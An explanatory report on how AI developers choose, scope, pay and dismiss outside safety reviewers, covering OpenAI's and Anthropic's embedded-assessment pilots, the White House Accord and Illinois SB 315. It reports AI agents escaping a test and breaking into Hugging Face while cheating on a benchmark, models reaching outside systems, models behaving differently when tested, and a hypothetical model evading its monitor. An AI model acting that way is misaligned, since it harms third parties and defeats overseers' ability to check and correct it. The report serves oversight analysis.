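# Who appoints and removes outside AI safety reviewers, and what say minority shareholders and other stakeholders have

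## Who are the outside reviewers, and what does it mean to control their appointment?

Companies that build the most capable AI systems test those systems themselves, and for some years they have also let outsiders test them. An outside reviewer is a person or organisation from outside the developer's staff that assesses its models, safeguards or safety practices. Outsiders check AI systems for the same reason they check company accounts and food hygiene. A developer in a hurry to release a product has a motive to find it safe, and the public can't see enough to check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a structural conflict of interest, with pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early. (Several of the paper's many co-authors work for reviewing organisations, so they have a stake in outside review.) But a reviewer who wants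 to see anything confidential needs the developer's permission, and in almost every case so far the developer has picked the reviewer, set the terms and decided whether the reviewer comes back.

Events in the summer of 2026 drew public attention to that arrangement. In July, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) escaped a test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Anthropic searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs that summer and found three cases in which its models had reached real outside systems. By the end of September, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to bring outside reviewers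 onto their premises, and executives of six companies had signed a White House document that included a pledge of outside assessment.

In June, shortly before the break-ins, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for a government agency able to block dangerous models, The Decoder reported.

### Four roles that share a few names

The White House document commits its signatories to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, though auditing and evaluating are two different jobs. Other sources use the terms just as loosely. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the programme that the company announced on 16 November as "embedded assessments", while Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes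 it as "embedded evaluations". Tomek Korbak, a safety employee whom OpenAI had fired, called it "embedded auditing" in a post quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

An evaluator tests a model, typically by giving it questions or tasks and analysing the responses. The aim is either to learn what the model can do, such as help someone break into a network or work with a pathogen, or to catch it lying or taking actions that nobody asked for. Much of this work is done remotely. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it remote access to the finished model and to a "railfree" version, along with the model's raw written reasoning. The result is a finding about one model at one time. Brundage and colleagues warn against reading more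 into it, since harm can also come from weak security, poor decisions by staff or a model that the developer uses only internally.

An embedded assessor works inside the developer for a period, with access to some internal systems and staff. Unlike a remote tester, the assessor can see how training changed the model, what the developer's own tests found, and why an engineer dismissed a warning. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months to look at training, evaluation and internal use. The level of access varies considerably. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke in September of "employee-like access", but the nonprofit research lab Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable. Embedded assessors may also serve the developer more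 than the public. Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work.

An auditor checks a company's claims against a stated standard and issues an opinion. Financial auditors, the established example, apply existing accounting rules that the client didn't write, an advantage AI auditors mostly lack. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing AI developers requires meaningful safety standards. They also grade audits on four levels by how much the auditor takes on trust, from relying heavily on what the company supplies to being able to rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice at the lowest level and judged the top two not yet feasible.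 An Illinois statute, SB 315, will nonetheless require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

Independent directors receive the reviewers' findings. They are members of the company's board who hold no job in the company and have no significant business with it. A reviewer can find a problem but can't order anyone to fix it. Directors acting together can, and they can also delay a release or replace the chief executive, but only if they hear of the problem. Brundage and colleagues therefore want boards to receive full reports even where the public gets a shortened version, and Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. "Independent" in a director's title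 normally means independent of management, so such a director may still depend on whoever elected them.

These labels describe engagements better than organisations, so knowing only that METR reviewed something doesn't tell a reader what it was in a position to find. METR did a remote evaluation in June and is also one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. In the autumn it published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's own risk report, which is closer to an auditor's work. It also published an account that autumn of how one of its employees and someone from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents.

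### Five powers over a reviewer

The power to fire a reviewer is one of five powers over the appointment, and probably not the most useful one to a developer that wants to avoid scrutiny.

Control over appointment starts with selection, which covers choosing the organisation, approving the individuals it sends, and deciding whether to appoint anyone at all. A developer that can compare several candidates can also look for a lenient one, which is why Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement across the industry.

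The second power is to set the scope, meaning which models, documents and staff the reviewer may examine, which questions the job covers, and how long the review may take. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine a model called Astra before its public release, but got four and cut down its assessment to fit. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, NPR reported. Developers can also set the scope through general guidance. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors to work to, including a principle that gives developers time to fix a problem before the reviewer publishes it. Where no outside standard exists, whoever sets the scope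 also partly sets the standard.

The third, payment, includes more than fees. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing power gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Access that rivals lack can be worth more to a research group than a fee.

The fourth power is to end the engagement, either by dismissing the reviewer midway or by letting the contract lapse. Letting it lapse draws less attention and needs no stated reason. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists reliance on regular contracts from a single company among the ways an assessor can lose independence without any fraud. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that a rule against tying pay to results isn't enough if the auditor suspects that future work depends on those results.

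The last power is to decide who sees the findings. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval of the text. In milder versions, the developer can remove confidential details, or send the full report to the board and a shortened one to everyone else. A reviewer can weaken this power by securing the right to tell readers what it could not examine or publish, which Apollo Research treats as essential to its pilot.

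Developers have legitimate reasons for some control over outside reviewers. Reviewers with deep access could leak a model or the methods behind it, and a company should have a chance to correct factual mistakes. Brundage and colleagues provide for both concerns. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects to a different kind of control, arguing that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what the investigators examine. A contract can let the developer check reviewers for security risks, which protects secrets, without letting it choose which employees they may question, which can change the findings. In practice, reviewers can seldom insist on such terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining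 power".

A developer that can't dismiss a reviewer may still be able to limit what it examines. In an invented case, a developer, Northgate, hires a reviewer, Larch, for twelve months, at a fee that makes up 40% of Larch's income. Under the contract, Northgate can dismiss Larch only if an arbitrator finds a breach of confidentiality, and Larch may examine only two named models and the records of their testing. In the fifth month, Larch reports that one of the models can evade the software that monitors it. A month later, Northgate starts using a third, stronger model internally. Larch asks to examine it, since the same fault would matter more there, but Northgate declines to add it to the contract. Larch keeps its position and its fee, but can study only the two original models, which are being phased out.

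The prospect of renewal also puts pressure on Larch. Its head knows that the contract ends in December and that Northgate can sign with somebody else without explaining why. She has salaries to pay, so the final report could come out slightly gentler than the draft even if nobody at Northgate mentions renewal. A single long, non-renewable term would remove that pressure, and a right to examine every model would solve the problem of the missing model, but neither would do both. Protection from dismissal, which Northgate would no doubt mention in its press release, would solve neither problem.

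### The chain of appointment

So far, "the developer" has meant a single actor. But a company is a chain of people who choose other people, and the five powers can belong to different people in that chain.

Shareholders own the company but don't run it. They elect a board of directors, which has final authority over management, appoints the chief executive and makes the largest decisions. The board usually hands particular subjects, such as pay or safety, to committees of a few directors each. Either a committee hires the outside reviewer, or management does so under the board's general supervision. The difference matters because when management hires the reviewer, it chooses who examines its own work.

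The chain of appointment starts differently at some companies. At Anthropic, a trust elects most of the directors, and at OpenAI, the committee that oversees safety belongs to the board of a nonprofit foundation. In both cases, someone still elects directors, and the directors or their subordinates deal with the reviewer.

Each link in the chain normally has power only over the next. A shareholder who thinks the reviewer is too lenient has no general right to replace it. The usual recourse is to vote against the directors at the next election and hope their successors choose a better one. A shareholder's influence can also grow along the chain. Under straight voting, the usual method, shareholders vote on each seat separately, so a holder of 51% of the votes fills every seat. Those directors then choose the committee.

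A shareholder's voting power need not match their ownership stake, because a company can issue several classes of shares with equal claims on its profits but different numbers of votes. In a hypothetical company with 100 million shares, for example, the founder holds all of Class B and outside investors hold all of Class A.

| Class | Holder | Shares | Votes per share | Part of the company owned | Part of the votes |
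|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Investors | 80 million | 1 | 80% | 28.6% |
| B | Founder | 20 million | 10 | 20% | 71.4% |

The founder could sell more than half of those shares and still win every vote. If a fraction *f* of all shares carries *k* votes each and the rest carry one, the holder of the first group has a majority when *kf* > 1 − *f*, or *f* > 1/(*k* + 1). The threshold is just over 9% of all shares at ten votes each, and under 5% at twenty. A company can also create a single share that carries a fixed percentage of the total vote, or one that carries the right to elect certain directors, and Anthropic has both kinds.

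A controller is a person or group that can decide shareholder votes or choose most of the board, however little of the company it owns. All other shareholders are the minority, even if they own four fifths of the company, as the investors in the table do. Founders defend unequal votes as protection against investors who would push for quick profits. That protection could help a founder keep a strict reviewer whom the investors find expensive, but it works equally well for a founder who prefers a lenient one. Either way, the investors in the table can't elect any director by their own votes under straight voting, so no director owes them a seat when the safety committee decides whom to hire.

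## Who appoints and can dismiss the reviewers today?

Until recently, AI developers called in outside reviewers after training, when a model was close to release, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. OpenAI describes the usual job as open-ended testing, in which a team uses its own methods to reach a conclusion about one capability. For GPT-5, the subjects included deception, laboratory planning and hacking. OpenAI chose the reviewers and the subjects but let the reviewers decide how to test.

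After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI decided how long outside investigators could spend on site. Mother Jones reports that the company first gave two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit two days, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. The three had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. With more days, they could have read more of the material themselves.

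### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that AI companies must slow how fast they improve their models. He also committed Anthropic to having independent observers evaluate its most powerful models, The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Altman made a matching promise for OpenAI the same day, according to Mowshowitz. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but cautioned that a handful of entities shouldn't control the oversight.

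Both companies described the access by comparing it to what their own staff have. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published six days after the essay, explains that evaluators with access comparable to an employee's can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about how the company builds and releases it, and speak directly to staff. METR made a more specific request in October, asking for the code and computing systems that an employee studying the same questions would normally have, including the training code, Mother Jones reports. A promise in this form is fairly easy to check, because the evaluators' access can be compared with that of the company's own safety researchers.

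Independence is harder to check. Anthropic acknowledged in its September post that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody had settled how to fund them. An evaluator with an employee's access could also have an employee's reasons to keep the company happy. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out the reviews. Employee-level access doesn't address that concern, because the company still chooses the evaluator.

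### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI named its first embedded assessors on 16 November, two months after Altman's promise. The company's post, which Mowshowitz and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quote, lists a subject for each assessor. Much of the work concerns alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend. METR's part concerns reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts a task many times and receives rewards for successes.

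| Assessor | Subject | Length | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | Four months | Not reported |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a second assessment, of monitoring, agreed in preliminary form | Not reported | METR's general policy is to take no money from AI companies |
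| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating for reward | Six weeks from early December | No fee; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs through analysis of a model's inner workings | Not reported | Not reported |

OpenAI selected all four. A company looking for lenient reviewers would probably have chosen others, and Mowshowitz, though critical of the terms, calls the partners credible. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* notes that Apollo's earlier research with OpenAI showed that models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. That finding is awkward for any developer that relies on tests. OpenAI has a reason to pick respected reviewers, because a favourable report from an unknown firm would persuade few people. But its selection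 in November doesn't commit it to choosing credible reviewers in future.

#### Approval of individuals

OpenAI must approve each embedded Transluce employee before the pilot starts, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI approves each team member in many of the agreements, but does not list those agreements.

Security and confidentiality checks protect OpenAI's secrets, and few reviewers would object to them. Conflicts of interest are more awkward for OpenAI to judge because it is the company under review. The public mainly worries that a reviewer might go easy on a company that could later offer them a job or a contract. OpenAI has less reason to look for that than for people with ties to a competitor or former employees who left on bad terms, and some of those people might make excellent reviewers. Transluce's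 announcement lists the grounds for screening but doesn't explain how OpenAI applies them.

Auditors and regulators often address the problem of future jobs with a cooling-off period, a fixed time during which someone who has reviewed a company may not work for it, or someone who has worked for it may not review it. Transluce lists no such period in its pilot terms, though it has a separate independence policy. Mother Jones, ITPro and UA.News don't report one for the other assessors either.

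The Goodfire agreement raises the question of whether a whole organisation has a conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable without a sale. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire's owners want to stay independent. Still, a financial auditor would face serious questions about its independence if a client had recently tried to buy it. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so the problem matters less than it would if the public relied on Goodfire's verdict.

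#### Scope and payment

OpenAI also set limits on each job. METR can choose its own priorities and experiments, but only within one training run and the access the two sides agree on. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI conceded in a footnote that this was narrower than the assessment METR had proposed in October. Apollo's six people must keep to agreed claims, named models and set periods. UA.News reports that OpenAI may withhold information from them because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information might look bad. Apollo had wanted more access, and TecnoAndroid reports that Apollo considers employee-level access, including to records a developer might prefer to hide, necessary for a truly independent assessment.

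Transluce will see a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, and a selection of the company's alignment tests. It can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant the request. Transluce will then report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. OpenAI keeps control of the scope but can't refuse a request in secret. This reporting requirement is probably the most useful protection in the published terms, since the pilot lasts six weeks and has no outside party to settle disputes.

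OpenAI seems to have less financial control over Transluce and METR than over a typical contractor, though both still need OpenAI to give them access. Transluce and its staff take no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI provides computing power, devices and desks. METR's policy of taking no money from AI companies, which according to The Straits Times also covers money from their executives, would rule out a fee from OpenAI. METR can afford this policy, having announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

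The press coverage doesn't disclose who pays for the Apollo and Goodfire assessments. This matters most for Goodfire, which will use its own commercial platform in the work. Readers can judge a paid review more easily when they know that someone paid for it and roughly how much.

#### Disputes

Only Transluce has published a detailed process for escalating disagreements. It first raises a dispute about access, redactions or other conditions with its contact at OpenAI. It can then take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or raise it with the committee directly.

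Direct access to the committee is useful because the managers whose work is under review could otherwise keep a complaint to themselves. But the committee is part of OpenAI, and Transluce's announcement mentions no arbitrator, regulator or other outsider who could order the company to hand over a document. If the committee sides with management, Transluce can finish the review with the information it has, or leave. In either case, it can tell the public that OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions.

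#### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Several AI safety researchers compared the announcement with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She said none of them could read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. Mowshowitz was glad that the assessments were happening at all, given that, as he put it, no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything. But he also noted that OpenAI had presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House document of September, without mentioning Altman's earlier and stronger pledge.

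It is debatable whether OpenAI admitted Apollo Research freely. ITPro describes a company under pressure, and reports that California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, alleging some 80 incidents of "loss of control". Being sued didn't oblige OpenAI to admit Apollo, but it gave the company a reason to look well supervised.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to staff whom it hadn't approved in advance. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

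Some of this is fair. Access to training records, source code and unreleased models is far more than most outside testers have had, and a company might reasonably start by giving limited access to people it can't discipline as it would an employee. But the lack of an industry standard doesn't explain the gap, because Altman had set a standard himself, and Transluce concedes that its own access falls short of it. So the critics are right about access in this first phase. OpenAI could still close the gap. Transluce says both sides intend to follow up in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, though they haven't finalised the details.

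### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. It chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, to test its models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work. Anthropic also said it would fund Accenture's work directly for now, The Straits Times reports. In the long term it wants the money to come from pooled or government sources.

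Anthropic's agreement with Accenture lets Accenture evaluate other developers and lets Anthropic bring in other evaluators, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* noted that the practical details remained unsettled.

#### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

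Accenture was already a business partner of Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies launched the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a unit with its own teams and sales effort, built around the Claude models. Anthropic described a programme involving about 30,000 Accenture professionals. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture would train them to promote business use of Claude, and that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier.

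One part of Accenture, Faculty, assesses whether Claude is safe, while another part helps clients install it. If Faculty found a serious fault, its colleagues would have to explain to those clients why they had recommended the product. Faculty's staff would see this difficulty even if nobody at Anthropic threatened them. Faculty would have much the same problem if it reviewed OpenAI.

Anthropic presents Accenture's business experience as an advantage, since a firm that helps companies and governments use AI knows how they use it in practice. Accenture's size may also help, because a consulting company with thousands of clients can survive losing one evaluation contract more easily than a small research group that depends on two or three. But Accenture could lose its wider partnership with Anthropic as well as the evaluation fee, and that would hurt people who have no part in the evaluation.

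On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times, their minimum conditions are that frontier AI companies (those that build the most advanced models) don't own or govern the evaluator, that it has no other significant commercial business with them, and that it accepts no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

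Anthropic doesn't own Accenture, and no report suggests that Accenture's pay depends on what Faculty finds. But the two companies have a joint business group built around Claude, which is hard to call insignificant. Accenture therefore appears to fail the letter's condition on other business, whatever the quality of Faculty's work.

The letter's reported conditions would still allow a developer to choose its evaluator, approve the staff, define the questions, pay a fixed fee and decline to renew. A nonprofit that met every condition could still depend on the developer for its next engagement. The letter therefore addresses a reviewer's financial ties better than the developer's power to appoint.

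#### METR and the three tiers

The Tribune reports that in September Anthropic was also in talks with nonprofits that would pay for their own participation. METR was the only one named. By 15 October, six METR employees had Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* adds that METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, subject to limited redactions.

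METR got these terms after some hard bargaining. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. According to NDTV, a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. METR already knew Anthropic well from reviewing one of its risk reports in 2025, when it received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. That experience helps METR know where to look, but it also gives METR a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

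METR refuses company money, but critics still question its independence. The Straits Times reports that critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, point to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. If those ties matter, they also matter in METR's current assessment of OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic. The letter's reported conditions don't cover friendships or shared donors, and the field is so small that a rule against them might leave very few qualified reviewers.

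Anthropic is sorting its evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions. Those in the highest tier also get employee-like access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reported in October that METR was the only evaluator in the highest tier. NDTV reported that Anthropic's other partnerships, including the one with Faculty, were at an early stage with more limited access.

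In September Anthropic had described embedded evaluators, Faculty first among them, as having access comparable to an employee's. A month later the evaluator with that access was METR, the one Anthropic doesn't pay. A company trying to buy lenient treatment would more likely have given that access to an evaluator it pays, so METR's appointment counts in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic still decides who enters which tier.

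The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the lowest tier, where it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights once the review is finished. This is a sensible way to build trust with a new partner, but it means that SecureBio must criticise Anthropic's work shortly before Anthropic decides whether to promote it to a higher tier. Anthropic could reduce the problem by publishing in advance what an evaluator must do to move up, such as handling secrets safely and meeting deadlines.

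Anthropic has also mentioned early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Nonprofits with their own funding would spare Anthropic the awkwardness of paying its reviewers, but only groups with enough donor support can place staff in another organisation's office for months without a fee. This limits Anthropic's choice to groups that donors already support, and a small laboratory with the right skills but no donors would need money from Anthropic or another source.

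UA.News reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The two are similar in that the reviewers are given a desk and a laptop, but they differ on appointment, because the regulator assigns the inspectors and a bank that dislikes them can't replace them.

### Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia

Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the same White House pledge of independent assessment as Anthropic and OpenAI. As of early December 2026, none of the four appears to have named an embedded assessor or published terms for one. Any arrangements they have for choosing, paying and dismissing such a reviewer are therefore unknown.

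Public statements from the companies' leaders don't establish who appoints or can dismiss reviewers. ITPro reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, backed Amodei's essay calling for slower development, but that doesn't commit xAI to any particular reviewer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, placed the responsibility on each company, arguing that a company shouldn't release a product unless it is confident the product is safe. On that view, an outside reviewer might be useful, but the company would still decide whether it needed one.

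### How an engagement ends

No early-termination clause is public for any of these arrangements. Transluce, which has disclosed the most, describes access, compensation, staff selection, disputes and publication, but not how either side could end the pilot early. Press accounts of the other agreements don't mention such a clause either. Contracts between organisations normally contain one, so these agreements probably include unpublished termination terms. Without seeing those terms, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI could dismiss Apollo at a day's notice or only for a serious breach, or whether Apollo would still have the right to publish its findings.

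In practice, a developer could remove an embedded team very quickly, because the assessors work on the company's premises and, at both OpenAI and Anthropic, use equipment that the company supplies. Switching off their accounts would end the assessment, regardless of the contract. The assessors might have a legal claim afterwards, depending on the contract, but a nonprofit with a six-week pilot is unlikely to spend two years in court over it.

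A developer would have little reason to dismiss its assessors abruptly. The dismissal would make news, and after the summer of 2026 most readers would assume that the assessors had found something. When the term is short, the developer can more easily wait for it to end. Suppose that Transluce objects to a refusal of access in the third week of its six-week pilot, and that the complaint takes two weeks to get from its contact at OpenAI to the Safety and Security Committee. By the time the committee answers, five weeks have gone. A two-week dispute would use up a third of Transluce's pilot but only about an eighth of Apollo's four months, and for a permanent team it would be a nuisance.

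When an assessor's term ends, the company can sign with another organisation. The assessor has no decision to contest, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the company dropped it for being too critical or it had finished its work. In a system of short pilots, non-renewal is therefore the practical way to remove an assessor, and a clause against early dismissal would change little.

The timing of the pilots adds to the pressure to win further work. Transluce's six-week pilot runs from early December to about mid-January, and the larger assessment it hopes to carry out would follow in early 2027. It may therefore be writing its report on OpenAI while negotiating with OpenAI over the next job. METR is in a similar position, with only a preliminary agreement on its second assessment. Nothing suggests that either group will soften its findings, and doing so would hurt its reputation.

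Reviews that cover several companies may have the same problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an exercise in which each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, but it depends on what the developers choose to share. A company that disliked one round could stay out of the next, and METR would have to decide whether to go ahead without it.

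Short terms can be justified because embedded assessment is new, and neither side knows yet how much time it takes, which records matter or how to handle secrets. A badly designed six-week pilot does less damage than a three-year contract with the same flaws. The assessor can also leave when the term ends, and can explain why if it has published its requests and the company's refusals. UA.News reports that Apollo calls its own pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

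A developer could keep the trial period and still give up some of its control over renewal. It could agree on the date and minimum scope of a second assessment before the first one starts, or promise to publish its reasons if it doesn't invite the assessor back. OpenAI's published terms contain neither commitment. The closest thing is Transluce's statement that both sides intend to follow up in early 2027, which gives outsiders a date after which they can ask what happened.

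## What do laws and public commitments say about choosing a reviewer?

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the terms on which they admit their reviewers, but a law or public pledge could limit those terms. Several such laws and pledges now exist for advanced AI, most of them adopted in 2026. They differ on whether outside review is compulsory, what makes a reviewer independent and who gets the report. Hardly any of them limit how long a reviewer may serve the same client or when the client may dismiss it. The European Commission's power to choose a reviewer is the clearest case of someone other than the developer making that choice, though the Commission will probably use it rarely.

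### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. In the first, a company puts controls on its models during training and use. In the second, an internal team checks that the controls work. The third layer is an independent external auditor or evaluator, and the fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors.

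Under the Accord, the outsider assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The Accord doesn't state who appoints the outsider, for how long, or on what grounds the company may end the arrangement. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it also creates no common auditor appointed by the government and no single method of testing. The company therefore chooses the outsider by default. It also largely sets the standard, since "as intended" presumably means as the company intended. A developer whose controls are weak but work as designed could get a clean report.

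The board committee is more promising. It is supposed to receive the external auditors' reports and make sure the company fixes what they find, so a manager can't quietly ignore a bad report. But the Accord doesn't give the committee the greater power to hire and dismiss the auditors. American law gives a listed company's audit committee both powers over its financial auditors, and the Accord could have done the same for safety auditors. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reads the fourth layer as a pledge that the committee will "oversee" the auditors. A committee could use that word to claim the power to appoint them, but nothing in the Accord obliges management to agree.

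All of this is voluntary. According to Mascellino, Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. The Accord says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Until then, the signatories will meet regularly to agree on standards, so the companies that hire the auditors will also help write the standards the auditors apply. Crowell & Moring warn that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, because plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. That risk could make the companies wary of agreeing on anything as specific as common contract terms for reviewers, even if they wanted to.

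Avani Desai (2026), who audits technology companies, objects in *Schellman CEO* that the Accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Nothing in the Accord rules out the case she describes, in which a firm accepts a narrow scope and issues a favourable report on controls it helped to design.

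Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as her article discloses. Her proposed remedies include minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts, independent quality checks and, where appropriate, accreditation. An accreditation rule would bring work to firms like hers and could shut out a nonprofit such as METR that has the technical skill but comes from a research background. Desai does say that experience in assurance doesn't automatically qualify anyone to assess every part of an AI system. A second critic, Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN, has a similar interest. According to the summary of his commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a credible audit market protects both the public and careful auditors, who would otherwise be undercut by cheaper, careless competitors.

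Their commercial interest is a reason to be careful with the remedies, but it doesn't weaken the complaint, which anyone can check against a page of text. Desai's list of minimum expectations would also let the developer choose its own assessor, and an auditor who sells to developers may not be eager to change that.

### Illinois: a yearly audit by an auditor the developer picks

Illinois has gone furthest among the American states in requiring audits. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026, imposes an audit duty with "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from developers' own paperwork to independent verification.

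The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and meet a $500 million revenue threshold, which counts affiliates' revenue. From 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, a developer must "annually retain a third party" to audit its compliance, so the developer chooses its auditor each year.

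The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Act's section on safety frameworks. A framework is a published document in which the developer explains how it identifies and manages catastrophic risks. The Act lists ten subjects the framework must cover but requires little of what the developer must promise in it. An auditor can report that a developer ignored its own framework, but has less basis for criticizing a developer that followed a weak one.

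#### Independence under the Act

To protect the auditor's independence, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment depend on the results. The auditor must also be competent, which includes having employed or contracted people with technical expertise in the safety of these models. Its report must name everyone who worked on the audit, describe any conflicts of interest they have, and explain how the firm manages such conflicts.

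The Act doesn't define "financial interest". Shares would surely count. A partnership like Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic is harder to classify, because Accenture earns money from Claude but hasn't been reported to own part of Anthropic. Illinois could read the phrase broadly and disqualify such a firm, or read it narrowly and accept disclosure instead. The narrow reading would allow an auditor to earn far more from a developer's other business than from the audit.

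The Act does not limit how many years an auditor may serve or restrict an auditor's dismissal. Suppose Northgate, the invented developer from earlier, hires Larch as its auditor for 2028. Larch finds that Northgate skipped two of the risk assessments its framework promised. Northgate publishes the report, as the law requires, and hires a different firm for 2029. This complies with the law, and Northgate does not have to explain the change. Outsiders can see the change because each year's report carries the lead auditor's signature, so a reporter who noticed a new name after a critical report could ask why Larch was replaced.

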